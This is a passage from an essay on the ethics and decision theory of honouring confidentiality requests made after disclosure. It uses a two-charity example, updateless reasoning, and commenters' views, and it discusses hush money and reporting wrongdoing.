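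Stoehler thought that refusing a late request might be better than granting it for nothing in return, but that a compromise could be better still for both sides. The discloser would learn from the mistake and make up any remaining loss, and the receiver would give up some of its freedom so that people would talk to it more openly.

### Guessing what one would have accepted

Under the would-have-agreed test, the receiver need not treat every request alike, but it has to judge its own case when it already knows what the information is worth. Suppose the second charity would have expected nine in ten confidential remarks from the first to leave it 0.5 better off, even with a non-use condition, and one in ten to leave it 3 worse off. Accepting such remarks on those terms would have been worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.15 on average, so it would have agreed. Once it has heard about the appeal, it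 knows that this is the bad case, and it may wrongly conclude that it would never have agreed to the condition.

For the test to work, the receiver must put aside what it has learned, including how much it would lose by keeping the secret. Updateless agents face the same difficulty when they decide how much of their knowledge to disregard. The second charity would have agreed if the director had said "I have some news, but you must not use it", but refused if she had said "I have a date that will stop you from holding your appeal". Nobody said either sentence, so the charity can imagine whichever one gives the answer it prefers.

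The discloser can't check the result, so she will find it easier to trust a receiver that has said in advance which conditions it accepts, or that has a record of accepting similar ones. Habryka had made his position fairly predictable by saying he usually refuses requests for confidentiality. The charities could also describe the conversation to someone neutral, leaving out the date and its consequences, and ask whether the second charity would have agreed.

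The answer also depends on the relationship. One commenter on *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* had sometimes promised not to use information against an adversary, generally after careful negotiation before the information was shared. The commenter had accepted such a condition after disclosure only twice, both times for good friends and with exceptions.

### What a predictable receiver gains

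Samin drew his rule from *planecrash*, a long online story that Yudkowsky co-wrote. Its hero, Keltham, comes from a world of unusually rational people. In the episode *the meeting of their minds*, Keltham reasons that a coherent agent never needs to bind itself, because if it would benefit from predictably doing something, it can just do it. The passage is about whether to change one's own goals, but the same reasoning would let a receiver honour requests without a contract.

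It supports this only where the receiver would benefit from being predictable. In the shared-plan example, the receiver often would. Suppose a fraction f of disclosers share their plans only with receivers they expect to honour them, and the rest share theirs without considering this. A receiver that honours every plan gets 3 each time. One that exploits every plan gets 5 from the careless disclosers and nothing from the others, or 5(1 − f) on average. Honouring is better when f is above 0.4. An updateless receiver would then honour even a plan that a careless discloser has already told it, as the hitchhiker pays after reaching the city. This assumes that the receiver can't tell the two kinds of discloser apart and so uses one policy for both.

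By the same reasoning, the receiver should not honour a late request about news like the date of the appeal without getting something in return. If it were known to honour such requests for nothing, people would tell it such news more often, and it would lose 3 each time. People who expect it to refuse won't tell it the news, so its payoff stays at 0. Habryka had this in mind when he described his rule as acting "in a timeless fashion". The receiver should honour these requests for nothing only if doing so brings other benefits, such as more useful conversations.

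The commenter Vaniver, who had read *planecrash*, made a related objection to Samin. In Vaniver's account, the story's gods can follow a policy of letting others tell them anything, on condition that they don't use it to harm whoever told them. Someone could even tell a god about a plot to assassinate it and ask how to improve the plot for both of them. Vaniver called this norm "mostly a plot device" and thought that it needs agreement beforehand, which people should rarely give. People find it hard to ignore what they know, while the gods can easily wall off part of their minds. Information is also less useful to someone who can't use it against an enemy. Anyone deciding whether to adopt the policy has to consider all of its effects, not only the useful warnings it might bring.

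Samin replied that he agreed about the decision theory. He would not have expected a stranger to follow the norm, but he had expected it of someone working with him on a common project. He thought even Keltham would have sighed and said that the request should have come first, but would then have refrained from using the information against someone who was not trying to harm him, unless the matter was extremely important.

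The two sides are closer than their rules suggest. Both accept that people should ask first, and both allow for payment when they don't. The remaining question is how much goodwill colleagues owe one another when one of them makes a mistake. The second charity can use updateless reasoning to work out which policy would serve its aims, given how disclosers will respond. That reasoning doesn't determine how much the second charity should care about the first's loss of 6. If several payments would be enough to keep the first sharing information, the two still have to bargain over the amount.

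### When the information reveals harm

An agreement between discloser and receiver may also be unfair to other people. Suppose the director had let slip at lunch that her charity was spending donations meant for woodland on something else. Suppose also that the donors would lose 10 if the second charity stayed silent. A payment of 4 might satisfy both charities, but it would be hush money, and the donors would still lose 10. The agreement would be unfair even if the second charity would have promised silence in advance, because that charity had no right to make such a promise at the donors' expense.

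Samin made an exception for cases like this. He distinguished secrets about bad conduct from harmless plans that would suffer if people knew of them early, and he supports people who report wrongdoing. Habryka's concern was broader. He believed that accepting only information one can use to other people's benefit was the foundation of corruption, and he objected to any promise that would stop him from interfering with plans he thought would do grave harm.

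Even an explicit promise of secrecy may not be binding when keeping it could allow harm. In *When are secrets best kept?*, the Ethics Centre asks whether someone who agreed to keep a friend's secret about an abuser, who may still be offending, has a stronger duty to prevent harm. A receiver that never promised anything has less reason to stay silent.

An exception for harm can make the whole rule useless, though. The second charity may sincerely believe that the first looks after its woods badly, and that any money it raises will do damage. If that belief were enough, the first would have no protection from anyone who disagreed with it, and those are the people it most needs protection from. The receiver's use of the information is a better guide than its beliefs. If the second learns that donations have been misdirected, it can tell the charity regulator, which gains it nothing, without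 moving its own appeal to April.
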